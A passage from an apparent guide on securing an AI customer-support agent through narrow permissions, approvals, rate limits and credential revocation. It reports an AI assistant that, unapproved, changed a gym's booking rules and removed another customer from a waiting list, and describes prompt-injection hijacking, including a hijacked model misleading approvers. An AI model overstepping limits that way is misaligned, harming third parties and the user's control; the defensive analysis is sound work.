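With both limits in place, the attacker can access only their own invoices, but can still try to manipulate what the agent writes, such as getting it to promise a refund the shop doesn't owe. Progent doesn't address attacks on the text of a reply.

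### Can anyone predict what a task needs?

If the rules are too narrow, the agent can't finish its work. For example, Dana's kettle may have arrived damaged, and the agent would then need a delivery record that nobody thought to include. But rules wide enough to cover every such case don't limit much. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that estimates of a task's needs are sometimes too narrow and sometimes too broad, and that agents often choose a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would do.

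*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that turns each trusted request into a short-lived certificate listing what the agent may do. The system let no unsafe action through in end-to-end runs, but it still accepted excess authority at rates of 9 to 27 percent, all of it for drafts that never ran. Removing this excess made the agents much less useful, and Zhu and Wang consider the certificates' precision the main remaining bottleneck.

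*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether a rule expresses what the user meant to allow and whether the software obeys the rule. Solvers and kernels can settle only whether the software obeys. This limitation matters most for general-purpose assistants. For the support agent, the shop could review a few weeks of logs, permit what ordinary tickets needed and send all other requests to an employee. It should also count how many legitimate requests the rules block, since staff who see too many failures will be tempted to restore the broad token.

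### Services that offer only broad permissions

Some services don't offer permissions as narrow as the shop wants. A storage service may offer only "read all files", and many connections don't use scopes at all. Leung (2025), in *Securing agentic AI*, a post for the login company Okta, reports that among third-party plugins connecting security products to Microsoft's Copilot, static API keys accounted for 75 percent, usernames and passwords for 20 percent and OAuth for 5 percent. Okta sells an alternative to static keys. The figures are from August 2025 and may have changed.

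The shop can put a small program between the agent and the service. The program holds the broad token and passes on only requests to read the warranty folder. A hijacked agent can then read only that folder, but anyone who steals the token can bypass the program. A broad token therefore also needs a vault, and having to use one is a good reason to prefer another supplier.

### Approvals that become routine

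The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to require human approval for high-impact actions, and to decide in advance which actions qualify rather than leaving that to the agent. People may stop reading the requests if they see too many. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, 6 percent of rule changes needed approval. At that rate, if the shop handled 500 tickets a day with three changes each, someone would have to judge 90 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless.

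The shop should forbid most unusual actions and require approval only for a few that are rare and hard to reverse, such as sending an attachment to an address that isn't on the customer's account. The approval request should show the actual recipient and file, not the model's summary of them, because a hijacked model could mislead the approver.

### Harm within the rules

An agent can cause trouble within its permissions, sometimes without an attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved these actions, and the assistant couldn't undo them.

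The gym could have prevented both actions by checking its rules on the server, because no customer's access should include editing someone else's place in the queue. Such checks can't stop a dishonest product description from misleading an agent that is allowed to choose between two suppliers. Shi and colleagues exclude this sort of manipulation from what Progent can prevent, because either purchase is within the task.

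Limiting how many times an agent can take a permitted action can reduce the damage from an attack. If the support agent can send at most one reply per ticket and 60 an hour, a successful attack can still produce a bad email but not thousands of them. The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Taken strictly, this advice would rule out an agent that handles customers' invoices.

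### What to revoke after extraction or probing

The shop should replace the credentials an attacker could have seen or used, which depends on what happened.

| What the shop discovers | What to replace |
|---|---|
| Someone extracted the system prompt | Any credential in the prompt, tool descriptions, memory or tool results available in those conversations |
| Someone collected answers to imitate the shop's fine-tuned model | Any credential that appeared in an answer, and any of the shop's API keys that the collector used |
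| Someone stole the fine-tuned model's weights | Credentials in the training data, credentials on the server that held the weights, and those of any account the thief used to get in |
| Someone ran code in the agent's environment | Every credential that the code could read or request |
| Someone copied the commercial model that the shop rents | Nothing on that account, because the shop's credentials aren't in it |

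If a token has never left a vault, probing alone is no reason to replace it. But the shop should still review its agent's permissions after any of these discoveries, because the attacker may now know which tools to target or be able to practice attacks in private.

If the shop cancels only a stolen access token, the thief can use the refresh token to get another. Cancelling the refresh token prevents this, but the current access token may keep working until it expires, especially at services that check tokens without contacting the login service. OAuth's revocation standard recommends that cancelling a refresh token also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, but not every login service does this. If access tokens last 15 minutes, the thief would have at most 15 minutes of access after the shop cancels the refresh token.

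According to *OWASP ASI03* (2026), a guide from the AI security company Adversa AI, the intruders in the Drift thefts used stolen refresh tokens. Waiting for the access tokens to expire would therefore not have stopped them.

The shop should stop the agent and close the leak before issuing new credentials, or the attacker may collect those too. It should then look for access the attacker created in the meantime, such as new API keys, guest users or unfamiliar connected programs. The Model Context Protocol's *OIDC refresh token guidance* warns that a malicious program could register itself as supporting refresh tokens to get long-lived access. Cancelling the support agent's tokens would not affect such a program, because it would have its own.

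The shop can't revoke a key that its model memorised from a stranger's public code. It can report the key to the company that issued it, as Leon did with the keys he found, and that company can cancel it for everyone.
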